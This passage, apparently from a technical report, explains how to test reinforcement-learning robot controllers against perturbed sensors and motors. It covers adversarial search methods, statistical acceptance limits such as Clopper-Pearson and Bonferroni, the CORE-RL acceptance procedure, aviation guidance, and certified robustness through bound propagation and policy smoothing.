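| Walker2d, 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant, 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | −872 | −2,580 |

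PA-AD did the most damage on three of the four robots, and its lead was largest on the Ant, which has the most readings. SA-RL did more damage than PA-AD on HalfCheetah, so a careful test needs both methods.

The choice of search matters even more for policies trained to resist attack, because training against one search method may not protect a policy from another. An ATLA-PPO policy for the Ant, trained against an SA-RL-style adversary, scored 5,359 undisturbed and 3,765 under SA-RL, but only 220 under PA-AD.

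### Search without gradients

Differential evolution needs neither gradients nor a trained adversary. It keeps a population of candidate errors and improves them by trial. Ayabe, Otomo and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations*, used it to look for damaging motor faults. They multiplied the command to motor i by 1 + δᵢ and held the list δ for the whole episode, so an error of −0.3 means that the motor delivers 70 per cent of the requested torque. The search runs as follows:

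1. Draw a population of random lists δ within the bound.
2. Build a rival for each list from the most damaging list so far and two random members a and b of the population: v = δ_best + F(δ_a − δ_b), with F drawn between 0.5 and 1.
3. Take each number of the rival from v with a probability of 0.7 and otherwise from the old list, making sure that at least one comes from v. Move any number outside the bound back to its edge.
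4. Run several episodes with the rival and replace the old list if the average reward is no higher.
5. Repeat for a set number of rounds, here 30.

As the population gathers around a damaging fault, the differences between its members shrink, and so do the search steps. Ayabe and colleagues used 15 candidates per motor, which gave 1,350 trials for the hopper's three motors, 2,700 for HalfCheetah's six and 3,600 for the Ant's eight. Differential evolution suits short lists of this kind, but it would probably make little progress on the 11,000 numbers needed to describe an error that changed at every time step of one full hopper episode.

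### Motor faults in policies trained from recordings

Ayabe and colleagues tested how well *offline* reinforcement learning withstands such faults. In offline learning, the policy learns from a fixed set of recordings and never acts in the environment during training. They compared three offline methods, trained on recordings of expert controllers, with three ordinary online methods, including PPO. The bound was 0.3 for the hopper and HalfCheetah and 0.5 for the Ant. Each figure below is the mean of three methods, each tested in 1,000 episodes.

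| Robot | Training | No fault | Random faults | Faults found by search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Offline | 2,533 | 1,624 | 376 |
| Hopper | Online | 3,039 | 2,036 | 426 |
| HalfCheetah | Offline | 10,814 | 7,756 | 595 |
| HalfCheetah | Online | 7,187 | 5,997 | 4,180 |
| Ant | Offline | 4,467 | 3,090 | −1,280 |
| Ant | Online | 5,641 | 4,183 | 1,427 |

On HalfCheetah, the offline policies do better than the online ones without faults and with random faults. With faults chosen by worst-case search, the offline policies lose 94 per cent of their reward, compared with 42 per cent for the online policies. A tester who relied on random faults would have chosen the offline policies, which are the wrong choice for a robot whose motors might fail in the worst way.

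The number of motors affects how much a random test can reveal. Suppose faults are damaging only near one corner of the set, where every motor's error has the harmful sign and is in the outer half of its range. A thousand random draws would include about 16 such faults for three motors, but on average only 0.24 for six motors and 0.015 for eight. The hopper's random results do vary very widely. One offline method averaged 2,027, and its standard deviation was 1,394, compared with 93 without faults. This suggests a mixture of good runs and early falls. In this case, a list of the worst random episodes would have revealed most of the problem without any search.

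Ayabe and colleagues attribute the weakness of offline policies to the narrow range of situations in expert recordings. They support this with offline policies trained on recordings of a less skilled controller, which cover more varied states and actions. On HalfCheetah, these policies scored only 5,536 without faults but still scored 3,281 under worst-case search. But they were also slower, and a weak motor may affect a slow gait less. The Ant results are better evidence for their explanation, because the expert-trained offline policies there scored lower than the online ones even without faults and still lost far more when faults were added.

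Ayabe and colleagues chose the bounds on the faults by looking at how far the policies' rewards fell, not by looking at real motors. With a bound of 0.5, a motor may deliver only half the requested torque. Reducing the Ant's bound to 0.3 raised the offline policies' average reward under worst-case search from −1,280 to 1,689.

### HalfCheetah under four searches

Chen and colleagues ran random errors, Critic, MAD and PA-AD on the same frozen policies, with false readings drawn or chosen anew at every step. These are the losses of discounted return on HalfCheetah with ε at 0.20:

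| Policy | Return with no perturbation | Random | Critic | MAD | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 422 | 100 | 141 | 304 | 399 |
| SA-PPO | 349 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 12 |
| ATLA-PPO | 346 | 17 | 50 | 181 | 259 |
| WocaR-PPO | 331 | 7 | 7 | 28 | 44 |

PPO loses about a quarter of its return to random errors and nearly all of it to PA-AD. Random errors lower the returns of ATLA-PPO and WocaR-PPO by only 17 and 7, to 328 and 324, and the gap between these returns is smaller than the variation between training seeds. Under PA-AD, ATLA-PPO loses 259 and WocaR-PPO only 44. More random episodes would have given more precise estimates of the same small losses but would not have exposed this difference.

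The Critic attack does no more damage to WocaR-PPO than random errors do. For the WocaR-PPO hopper policies at the same bound, the return rose by 2 under Critic and fell by 152 under PA-AD.

### When a search finds little

A policy's true worst-case score may be lower than the score a search reaches. If the search makes the policy fail, the tester has a concrete example to replay and examine. If it finds no failure, the policy may be robust, or the search may have had a poor objective, too little training or a bad setting.

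Even that estimate can be biased, because a search compares averages from a limited number of episodes. Among thousands of candidate errors, the one with the lowest measured reward usually scored low partly by chance, so its measured reward is lower than its true average. The tester should run the selected error again on fresh episodes and report only those results. Ayabe and colleagues' 1,000 episodes with the selected fault serve this purpose.

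An adversary also has to be fitted to the policy under test. In the treatment study, Xie and colleagues tested policies on disease that behaved differently from the model used in training, with 32 variants of the tumour's growth and of the competition between drug-sensitive and drug-resistant cells. They froze each policy and used PPO to train a new adversary against it, which chose a variant each month. With the adversary in control every month, the policy trained on the normal model averaged 17.5 months, and the most robust policy averaged 25.1. The established treatment rule, which stops the drug when the marker has halved and restarts it when the marker returns to its original level, averaged 11.7 months, worse than the 12.7 for giving the drug continuously. The adversaries were trained to be best responses, as Xie and colleagues describe them, but stronger ones may exist.

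Reusing an adversary from another policy would have weakened the test. In *Adversarial Fine-Tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control*, Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) compute a set of damaging motor faults once, against an offline policy, and then reuse them while training the policy further. This saves a lot of computation during training. But using the same faults as a final test would overstate the new policy's robustness, because it was trained on them and may have developed different weaknesses.

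### Checking the search

The most useful check is to run several different kinds of search and keep the largest loss at each bound. PA-AD was usually the strongest in Chen and colleagues' experiments, but against the WocaR-PPO policies for HalfCheetah at ε = 0.10, it caused a loss of only 3.0, while MAD caused a loss of 8.8.

A gradient search can stop at a point where every small step reduces the damage, even though a more damaging point exists elsewhere in the set, so the tester should restart it from many random points. Learned adversaries need several training seeds, just as policies do. The tester should also check whether more computing time increases the damage. If doubling the time still increases it noticeably, the search has not finished.

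These checks take a lot of compute. Chen and colleagues trained each PA-AD adversary for one million steps, half as many as they used for a policy. Three restarts at each of four bounds would take 12 million steps, six times as many as training the candidate.

The true worst-case loss cannot shrink as the bound grows, so the tester should also check each search separately for a loss that does. For WocaR-PPO on HalfCheetah, the loss to PA-AD fell from 6.6 at ε = 0.05 to 3.0 at 0.10. This drop may be noise, since it is smaller than the variation between training seeds, about 7 to 8 points. If it is not noise, the adversary trained at 0.10 missed an attack that was still available. The tester can settle this by running the adversary from the smaller bound again at the larger one. The maximum over all four searches rose from 6.6 to 8.8, so a report with only that maximum would have hidden the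 drop.

Similarly, in the treatment study, the average for the established rule rose from 19.04 to 19.13 months when Xie and colleagues let the adversary control the disease in 10 per cent of months instead of none. The trained adversary was therefore not quite the worst possible one, since it could have matched the lower figure by choosing its variants at random. The difference is far too small to affect any conclusion.

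Testers can also check the search program on a case with a known answer. For controller B in the earlier example, simple algebra gives a worst position of 0.125. If the program cannot get close to that value, testers have no reason to trust it on a neural network.

### When gradients mislead

A search that follows gradients can miss failures that exist, as research on image classifiers has shown. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine published defences and found that seven relied on making gradients useless to an attacker. With attacks adapted to each defence, they broke six of the seven completely and one partly. The classifiers had seemed robust in the original tests because the search had failed.

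The same thing can happen by accident in a controller. Suppose a program rounds every reading to the nearest 0.1 before the policy receives it. A tiny change in a reading of 0.24 has no effect on the action, so the gradient is zero and MAD stays at its starting point. But an error of 0.02 turns 0.24 into 0.26, which rounds to 0.3 instead of 0.2, and the action may change a lot. The gradient search misses such errors, so its failure doesn't show that the controller is safe. PA-AD can fail in the same way, because its actor usually follows gradients too.

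A gradient search may be missing the worst errors if it does less damage than random errors, if a search without gradients does more damage, or if the policy appears to survive error bounds so large that the readings no longer carry useful information. In any of these cases, the tester can use SA-RL or differential evolution, or search with a smooth approximation of the rounding step and then test the resulting errors on the real controller. Critic's failure against WocaR-PPO on the hopper fits the first case. The cause may be its unsuitable objective rather than the gradients, but in either case the failure is not evidence of robustness.

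### Whether the worst case could happen in operation

Many engineers object that worst-case errors would never occur. The adversaries in these experiments have access to the true state, and some also have access to every weight in the network. They choose all the errors together at each step to do the most harm. Errors in a thermometer and a power meter aren't coordinated in this way, and the objection is sound if the errors are small, independent and redrawn at each step. On HalfCheetah at ε = 0.10, PPO's return under random errors was 383, compared with 328 for WocaR-PPO. For a robot with only that kind of noise, choosing WocaR-PPO would reduce performance to protect against worst-case errors that don't occur.

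Often, however, the tester doesn't know that the errors are independent. The damaging pattern may also be ordinary, like the constant offset in the hopper's height reading, which a badly mounted sensor could cause. Even a combination that arises once in a million hours would occur about nine times a year in a fleet of 1,000 robots that run continuously. And someone who gains from the failure, such as a thief or an opponent in a game, can cause the harmful pattern deliberately.

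The tester can check whether the objection applies to a particular failure by simplifying the error that caused it. The tester can first replace the changing error with its average, held constant for the whole episode, then remove one reading at a time from the error and reduce its size. If the policy still fails under a simple error that a known fault could produce, the failure belongs in the report as a practical risk. If the failure disappears as soon as the errors lose their exact timing, it is less urgent, at least when nobody is trying to cause it.

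A test can also keep the worst-case search but restrict the adversary. Xie and colleagues treated errors in the blood marker as random, because laboratory and biological variation is not adversarial. They used an adversary only for the course of the disease, whose parameters came from the records of just 32 patients. They also varied the share of months the adversary controlled from none to all, so the tests ranged from random variation to the worst case. Even this adversary may be too free, since it can switch between variants of the disease model every month in response to the patient's measurements. Xie and colleagues note that tumours can develop new forms of resistance during treatment. That justifies allowing some change, but not a new disease model every month. Requiring the adversary to keep one variant per patient would better test the effect of errors in the estimated parameters.

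## How many episodes are needed, and when to accept or reject

Suppose a tester runs the hopper for 50 episodes with random sensor noise and it never falls. The observed failure rate is zero, but a policy that falls in one episode in twenty would also complete 50 episodes without a fall about 8 per cent of the time. The tester therefore needs an upper limit on the true failure rate that allows for luck.

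### What a clean run shows

Let p be the true probability that an episode fails, by a definition of failure fixed before the test. If the episodes are independent, the probability of N clean ones in a row is (1 − p)^N. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of p at which this probability has fallen to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N)

After 50 clean episodes the limit is 5.8 per cent. Turning the formula round gives the number of clean episodes needed for a given limit:

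| Failure rate to rule out | At 90% confidence | At 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 59 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 |

For small failure rates, the 95 per cent limit after N episodes is roughly 3/N, so reducing it tenfold takes ten times as many episodes.

The 95 per cent confidence level describes the test method. If many policies with a true failure rate of 5 per cent each ran 59 episodes, at most one in twenty would finish without a failure. A policy that passes doesn't necessarily have a 95 per cent chance of being good, because that chance also depends on what share of the tested policies are bad.

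A rule that allows no failures also rejects many good policies. A policy that fails in 1 per cent of episodes has a 55 per cent chance of completing 59 episodes without a failure. If the test instead runs 181 episodes and allows up to four failures, that policy passes about 96 per cent of the time. A policy that fails in 5 per cent of episodes has about a 5 per cent chance of passing either test.

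### When some episodes fail

For k failures in N episodes, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of only δ:

Σ C(N, i) pⁱ (1 − p)^(N − i) = δ, summed over i from 0 to k

Here C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose which i episodes fail, and δ is 0.05 for 95 per cent confidence. With k = 0 only the term (1 − p)^N remains, which is the formula for a clean run. The guarantee holds for every N and every p. The more familiar interval, based on the normal curve, is approximate and becomes unreliable when failures are rare. After a clean run it has zero width, however many episodes the run had.

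GS and colleagues list how many episodes it takes to show a failure rate of at most 5 per cent at 90 per cent confidence:

| Failures observed | Episodes needed | Observed failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 0% |
| 1 | 77 | 1.3% |
| 3 | 132 | 2.3% |
| 10 | 306 | 3.3% |
| 50 | 1,202 | 4.2% |
| 100 | 2,275 | 4.4% |

They suggest starting with few episodes and adding more only while a pass still looks feasible. This saves computing time, but the figures in the table assume that the tester fixed N in advance. Suppose a tester accepts the policy after 45 episodes if there are no failures, and otherwise continues to 77, 105 and 132 episodes, accepting it if the total number of failures is at most one, two or three respectively. A policy with a true failure rate of 5 per cent then has about a 20 per cent chance of passing, twice what the tester would report. Anyone who wants to stop early needs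 a sequential test, whose limits allow for repeated looks at the data.

### When episodes are not independent

The Clopper–Pearson limit requires independent episodes that all come from the distribution named in the report. GS and colleagues meet this condition by drawing a new starting state and new noise for every episode and resetting the simulator completely between episodes.

Tests built on a small set of reference items often violate the assumption that episodes are independent. Suppose a tester runs 100 episodes from each of ten starting states and sees no failures. Treating all 1,000 episodes as independent gives a 95 per cent upper limit of 0.3 per cent on the failure rate. But if the starting state almost entirely determines whether the policy fails, the tester has effectively made only ten observations, and the limit for new starting states is 26 per cent. To lower it, the tester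 would need more starting states rather than more episodes from the same ten. When cases come in groups, the tester can treat each group as the unit, as Sawada and Kasahara do by resampling whole tasks to compute their intervals.

If the tester wants a conclusion about only those ten starting states, the noise is the only source of randomness, and a separate limit for each state is the appropriate result.

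### Judging many settings at once

A robustness test usually covers several noise levels, and each additional level gives an unreliable policy another chance to pass by luck. If a policy fails slightly more than the permitted 5 per cent of the time at each of nine levels, and the tester judges each level at 90 per cent confidence, the chance that the policy passes at least one is about 61 per cent.

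The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error equally among the settings. For nine settings and an overall δ of 0.10, each gets 0.10/9, or about 0.011. The chance of any error cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances, so all nine limits hold at once with at least 90 per cent confidence, even if the results are related. To rule out a failure rate of 5 per cent, each setting needs 88 episodes without a failure instead of 45. The requirement grows slowly with the number of settings, reaching 135 episodes each for 100 settings.

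A tester needs no correction if they accept the candidate only when it passes at all nine settings. A candidate that is bad at even one setting has at most a 10 per cent chance of passing there, and therefore at most that chance of passing overall. The correction is necessary when the tester runs the whole grid and then approves the candidate for whichever settings it passed.

### CORE-RL's accepted region

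CORE-RL, which GS and colleagues published in October 2026, approves settings in this way. It is meant for buyers who can run a vendor's policy but cannot inspect it. The procedure has five steps:

1. Define failure, here with the combined measure of task and safety failures.
2. Set up a grid of noise levels. The main one combines noise of 0, 5 and 10 per cent on the observations with the same three levels on the actions, measured against the range of each variable.
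3. Run 10,000 independent episodes at each of the nine settings.
4. Compute the Clopper–Pearson upper limit for each setting, with 90 per cent confidence for the grid as a whole.
5. Accept the settings at which this limit is at most 5 per cent. Together they form the policy's *operational design domain*, the conditions under which the buyer may use it.

In the SafetyPointGoal task, a simulated robot has to reach a goal without too high a safety cost. The policy trained with TRPO-Lag failed in the following shares of episodes under Gaussian noise, which follows a normal distribution:

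| Noise on actions | No observation noise | 5% observation noise | 10% observation noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9% | 38.9% | 67.4% |
| 5% | 3.1% | 39.7% | 67.3% |
| 10% | 3.0% | 39.6% | 68.2% |

The accepted region is the first column, so the policy tolerates inaccurate motors but passes only with exact observations, which no real sensor provides. The boundary lies between 0 and 5 per cent observation noise, where the grid has no points, so a buyer whose sensor has an error of 1 per cent cannot tell whether the policy is acceptable. Testing a finer grid in that range would be more useful than running more episodes at the existing points.

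The TRPO-Lag policy for SafetyCar failed in 4.6 per cent of undisturbed episodes and was narrowly rejected because its upper limit was 5.1 per cent. Without the correction for nine settings, the upper limit would have been about 4.9 per cent and the policy would have passed.

The same policy passed with 5 and 10 per cent noise on its actions, where it failed in 4.4 per cent of episodes, so its accepted region includes those noise levels but not zero noise. The differences between these failure rates could be due to chance, so they are not evidence that noise helps. A rejection means that the test has not shown the failure rate to be at most 5 per cent. It does not show that the rate is higher. If the true rate is 4.6 per cent, a tester would need more than 35,000 episodes per setting to have a 90 per cent chance of a pass.

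Delay had a larger effect. In GS and colleagues' detailed figures, this policy passed at every setting with a delay of two or five steps and failed at every setting without delay, which contradicts their description of it as unreliable when its actions arrive late. Its average reward fell from 23.4 to 18.6 with a delay of five steps, so the car may have had fewer safety failures because it achieved less.

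### A bound on average reward

An average return needs a different formula, because it is not a count of failures. CORE-RL uses Hoeffding's inequality. If every episode's return lies between a and b, then with confidence 1 − δ

true mean ≥ observed mean − (b − a) · √( ln(1/δ) / (2N) )

For the SafetyPointGoal policy without noise, the observed mean is about 22 and the lower bound is about −278. With N = 10,000 and δ = 0.10/9, the square root is 0.015. The gap of 300 therefore implies an assumed range of about 20,000 between the lowest and highest possible return.

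The formula is this conservative because it uses no information about the returns beyond their range and mean. It has to allow for the widest possible spread, with half of the episodes at each extreme, even if the observed returns are close together. Since the range and N are the same at every setting, it always subtracts 300 from the mean. The largest Gaussian noise reduces the observed mean from 22 to 1, a nearly complete loss of performance. The bound only falls from −278 to −299, a change that a buyer who saw only the bounds would hardly notice.

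Reducing the gap from 300 to 2 by running more episodes would take about 225 million episodes per setting. A narrower range of possible returns would help much more. If the tester could show from the reward function that returns always lie between −50 and 50, the gap with 10,000 episodes would be 1.5. The tester could also set a minimum acceptable return before the test, count the episodes that fall below it, and use the Clopper–Pearson limit. A gap of 300 matters less when the score is high. For SafetyAnt, where the TRPO-Lag policy averages 2,863, subtracting 300 still leaves a useful bound of 2,563.

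### What the interval does not cover

A confidence limit accounts for random variation in which episodes are sampled from one stated distribution. With 10,000 episodes it can be very tight, which makes it easy to forget how much besides the sample could change.

A limit on the failure rate under random noise does not cover perturbations chosen by search, which can defeat a policy that random noise rarely harms. Running many episodes against one attack gives a limit for that attack only. GS and colleagues tested the SafetyPointGoal policy against an attack they call adversarial, and the policy passed at all nine settings. When the attack could change observations by up to 0.06, the policy failed in 2.9 per cent of episodes, whereas uniform random noise of 5 per cent on the observations made it fail in 25 per cent. If the two perturbation sizes are on the same scale, the attack did much less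 harm than random noise, and the pass mainly reflects a weak attack.

The limit also depends on the form of the noise. At the largest setting on both observations and actions, the SafetyPointGoal policy failed in 68 per cent of episodes with Gaussian noise and 48 per cent with uniform noise. A report that gives only "10 per cent noise" is therefore incomplete. Changes to the scene can matter as much. With no noise, a rearrangement of the SafetyCar course that GS and colleagues label "mild" raised the TRPO-Lag policy's failure rate from 4.6 to 18.9 per cent. The PPO policy's rate rose from 19.5 to 90.9 per cent under the mild rearrangement, but only to 68.3 per cent under one labelled "hard". The labels are evidently a poor guide to how difficult a layout is for a given policy.

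The limit also does not apply to policies trained with other seeds. For a claim about the training method, each training run counts as one sample. To show with 95 per cent confidence that at least 95 per cent of runs yield an acceptable policy, a developer would need 59 runs with different seeds, all of which pass. For the same reason, a test result does not carry over to a retrained policy, even if the developer changes only the seed.

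### Choosing the best of many candidates

Selection can turn an honest test into a misleading one. Suppose that a developer has 20 candidates, each with a true failure rate of 5 per cent, and runs 100 separate episodes with each. The probability that a given candidate fails at most once is

0.95¹⁰⁰ + 100 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹⁹ = 0.037

If a developer tests 20 candidate controllers on 100 episodes each, and each has a true failure rate of 5 per cent, the probability that a given candidate fails at most once is 0.037. The probability that at least one of the 20 does so is 1 − (1 − 0.037)²⁰, or 53 per cent. For one failure in 100 episodes, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is 4.7 per cent. The developer is therefore more likely than not to find a candidate that seems better than the 5 per cent limit, although none of them is.

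The simplest remedy is to choose the candidate on one set of episodes and test it on another. In the example, the chosen candidate would have a 3.7 per cent chance of repeating its good result on 100 fresh episodes. The developer can also correct for the 20 candidates in the same way as for 20 settings. This raises the number of clean episodes each candidate needs at 95 per cent confidence from 59 to 117.

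Adjusting a single policy in response to test results is also a form of selection. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, warns in its guidance on machine learning that such changes may invalidate the test set. The developer should at least count every version that has run on the test cases, including discarded ones.

### Comparing two candidates on the same cases

To compare two candidates, the tester can run both on identical cases, with the same starting states and the same random numbers for the noise. Some cases are harder than others, and pairing removes this source of variation from the comparison.

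Each case then has one of four outcomes. Cases in which both candidates succeed or both fail don't help to decide between them, so the test uses only those in which exactly one fails. If the candidates are equally good, each is equally likely to be the one that fails.

Suppose that candidate A fails in 20 of 200 cases and candidate B fails in 10 of the same 200. If both fail in eight of them, A alone fails in 12 and B alone in 2. The probability of a split at least this uneven in 14 fair coin tosses is 1.3 per cent, which is good evidence that B is better. If they never fail in the same case, the split is 20 to 10, and the probability of one at least that uneven is about 10 per cent. The failure rates are the same in both situations, so a report also needs to give the number of cases in which only A fails and the number in which only B fails. Without these counts, it can also hide improvements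 and regressions that cancel in the average.

Sequential tests can reduce the number of episodes needed to compare policies. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) presents one for robot policies that learn from demonstrations. The test assumes that the new policy is no better than the old one and continues until the evidence against this is strong enough. Easy comparisons therefore end early, and the risk of wrongly declaring an improvement stays within a limit set in advance. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reports that sequential testing of simulated robots saved 25 to 35 per cent of the episodes, or about 500 to 700 out of 2,000. Scores that give partial credit for unfinished tasks could save even more, because they contain more information than success or failure alone.

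With more than two candidates, the tester can compare them in pairs, but 20 candidates make 190 pairs, and the results again need a correction for multiple comparisons. The best candidate may still be too unreliable to use, so the tester also needs an acceptance limit.

### Who sets the acceptance limit

Statistics can show whether a policy meets a limit, but the limit depends on how much harm a failure does and how often the controller will run. The 5 per cent limit in CORE-RL is an example, and GS and colleagues leave the choice to the organisation that will use the policy. A limit of 5 per cent would be far too high for many machines. A hopper that falls in 5 per cent of its eight-second episodes falls about once every 160 seconds. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a hopper falls at most once a year in continuous operation, a tester would need about three years of simulated operation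 without a fall.

The definition of failure can affect the decision more than the percentage does. GS and colleagues recomputed their results for several safety budgets. Under their adversarial attack, these are the upper limits on the failure rate for the TRPO-Lag policies, averaged over the nine settings:

| Safety budget per episode | SafetyCar | SafetyPointGoal |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 46.4% | 47.5% |
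| 50 | 22.0% | 19.9% |
| 100 | 5.2% | 3.3% |
| 250 | 2.3% | 1.5% |

Raising the budget can make a policy pass without any change to the policy or the 5 per cent limit. The budget therefore needs its own justification, such as the amount of contact or the time in a danger zone that causes damage. The vendor should not choose it alone, because the vendor gains from a generous one. The operator knows how the machine will be used, but the people exposed to a failure may be neither the operator's staff nor its customers. If they are members of the public, a regulator has reason to set the limit or at least review it.

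EASA published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in aviation in March 2024. One objective requires applicants to verify that a trained model remains stable under expected disturbances, such as sensor noise, throughout the conditions it is designed for. Another requires them to verify that the model is robust in adverse conditions, and the accompanying advice includes adversarial test cases. Neither objective gives a distance bound, a maximum failure rate or a confidence level. EASA expects applicants to use the measured performance in the system's safety assessment. For supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, it initially excludes the most safety-critical components. This issue leaves reinforcement learning to a later update.

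EASA has since begun to turn its guidance into rules, proposing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the European Union's AI Act. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025), the proposal sets out a general framework for systems that learn from data, and a second proposal, planned for 2026, is to apply that framework to individual fields of aviation.

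An applicant therefore has to derive the failure limit from the safety assessment and show the derivation. Anyone who cites a standard for the limit, such as the ISO/IEC 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks, should quote the clause that contains the number. The acceptance rule also has to state the perturbation distribution, the number of episodes, the confidence level and the number of failures allowed, because a 5 per cent failure limit is a much weaker requirement if the tester can choose these after seeing the results.

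## Proving robustness for every perturbation within the bound

A certificate covers every perturbation within the bound, including those that no search found, whereas a confidence limit from 10,000 episodes applies only to the kinds of perturbation that the tester ran. The earlier algebra proving that controller B stays within 0.125 of its target was a small certificate. A neural network doesn't reduce to one line of algebra, so researchers prove a cautious estimate of the worst case instead of calculating it exactly.

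Some certificates prove that, for a single decision, the policy takes the same action, or an acceptable one, for every reading in one perturbation set. These proofs need only the network. Others concern the return of a whole episode, so they must also account for how the environment responds to each action.

### Passing a range of readings through a network

Bound propagation starts with a range for each reading and calculates, layer by layer, a range that must contain the network's output. Suppose a car can go or brake, and its only reading is the distance d to an obstacle in metres. Its network has two hidden units of the common ReLU type, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero:

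h₁ = ReLU(d − 2),  h₂ = ReLU(d)

From these it estimates the future reward, or Q-value, of each action:

Q(go) = 5h₂ − 3h₁ − 4,  Q(brake) = h₁ + 4

At a reading of 2 metres, going is worth 6 and braking 4, so the car goes. If the sensor can be off by 1 metre, the true distance is between 1 and 3 metres. The simplest form of bound propagation then takes three steps:

1. The input to the first unit, d − 2, is between −1 and 1, and the input to the second is between 1 and 3.
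2. Therefore h₁ is between 0 and 1, and h₂ is between 1 and 3.
3. Q(go) is at least 5 × 1 − 3 × 1 − 4 = −2, and Q(brake) is at least 4.

The bound of −2 is valid but too low, since the true minimum is 1. The bound combines the value of h₂ at 1 metre with the value of h₁ at 3 metres, and no single distance produces both.

Everett and colleagues use a version that keeps track of the original reading. If a unit's input z can be anywhere from a negative number l to a positive number u, they enclose its output between two straight lines:

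z · u/(u − l) ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ (z − l) · u/(u − l)

For h₁, l = −1 and u = 1, so the lower line is 0.5(d − 2) and the upper line is 0.5(d − 1). Substituting the upper line gives Q(go) ≥ 3.5d − 2.5, a bound that is lowest at 1 metre.

| Action | Value at 2 m | True minimum from 1 to 3 m | Bound from ranges | Bound from lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 6 | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| Brake | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3.5 |

The lines give the exact answer for going, but for braking they give a slightly worse bound than the ranges do. Both methods give valid bounds, so a tester can use the higher one for each action.

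In larger networks the slack usually builds up from layer to layer. Computing the exact range is NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it quickly for every network. The approximate method is faster. According to Everett and colleagues, the technique they build on can check one image in under 200 milliseconds on a network that recognises handwritten digits.

With a smaller sensor error, the same calculation can certify the original decision. If the reading is off by at most 0.2 metres, going is worth at least 5.0 and braking at most 4.2, so the network selects going at every distance in that range.

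### The action with the best guaranteed value

An error of 1 metre changes the car's decision, so nobody can prove that the decision stays the same. At a distance of 1 metre, braking is worth 4 and going only 1. A program that classifies images could attach a warning to its answer, but a controller must still act. Everett and colleagues therefore choose the action with the highest guaranteed value, which in this example is braking, with 3.5 against 1 for going.

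Their method also bounds how much value this caution can lose, by subtracting the guaranteed value of the chosen action from the highest value any action could have. Going has an upper bound of 9.5 and braking has a guaranteed value of 3.5, so braking loses at most 9.5 − 3.5 = 6. The largest loss that can actually occur is 3, when the obstacle is 3 metres away.

In simulations of a robot moving among pedestrians and a cart balancing a pole, the method recovered much of the performance lost to false readings. It needs a list of actions to choose from, so it cannot be applied directly to the hopper, whose torques are continuous.

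The guarantee covers the network's estimates of future reward, and Everett and colleagues assume that training has made them correct. If the network overvalues going on an icy road, the bound is valid for its estimate, but that estimate is too high. Even a correct Q-value, learned from accurate readings, leaves out the harm that false readings could do at later steps. The new rule for choosing actions also creates a different controller, which needs its own closed-loop test.

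RADIAL, one of the training methods in the Overcooked comparison, uses output bounds of this kind during training. It penalises the network when the possible values of good and bad actions overlap within the perturbation set. The trained policy needs no extra calculation when it runs, and its decisions are easier to certify. *CROP* compared nine training methods designed for robustness. RADIAL had the strongest certificates on the Atari game Freeway, but the ranking depended on the game.

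### Why proofs for single steps do not add up

As with agreement scores, proofs about single decisions guarantee robustness over a whole episode only if they cover every state the policy visits, because one changed action can lead to states for which nobody has calculated a certificate. The proofs for Zhang and colleagues' robust Pong policy covered none of the states it visited.

Proving that a perturbation changes none of a controller's actions is also stricter than necessary, since the controller can still play well if some of them change. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) point out in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* that a Pong player's actions matter much more when the ball is approaching the paddle than when it is moving away. They therefore certify the total reward and let individual actions change.

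Policy smoothing adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every observation before the policy receives it. If σ is 0.2 and an adversary shifts a reading by 0.02, the policy receives almost the same distribution of values as it would without the shift, so the outcomes cannot change much. Researchers had already used this idea to certify image classifiers. Their proof compares two bell curves of identical shape, one centred on the true image and the other on the shifted image.

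In an episode, the adversary can react to what has already happened. Suppose the agent's first action reveals whether the noise pushed its first reading up or down. The adversary can then shift the second reading up in one case and down in the other. Together, the two readings no longer follow a bell curve with a shifted centre, so the proof for images does not apply.

Kumar and colleagues closed this gap by first showing that an adversary gains nothing by choosing its perturbations at random. They then showed that reacting to events or spreading the perturbation over many steps can't weaken the guarantee more than putting the whole allowed perturbation into the first number of the first observation. The guarantee can therefore be calculated by comparing two normal distributions.

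### The formula for a whole episode

Let p be the probability that the smoothed policy succeeds without an adversary. In practice, p is a lower confidence limit from sampled episodes. Let B be the L2 length of all perturbations in the episode together. Then

success probability under attack ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ )

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

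The formula comes from the worst game that Kumar and colleagues could construct, in which the agent succeeds exactly when the noise in one number stays below a threshold. For a success probability of p, the threshold must be σΦ⁻¹(p). If an adversary adds B to the number, the noise must stay below σΦ⁻¹(p) − B, and dividing by σ gives the formula. Because such a game exists, nobody can improve the bound without more information about the environment or the policy.

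With p = 0.95, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.645. For σ = 0.2 and B = 0.2, the guarantee is Φ(0.645), or 74 per cent. But B covers the entire episode. If the adversary can shift each observation by an L2 length of 0.05, B grows with the square root of the number of steps:

| Steps | Total budget B | Guaranteed success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 92% |
| 16 | 0.20 | 74% |
| 100 | 0.50 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 1.58 | practically zero |

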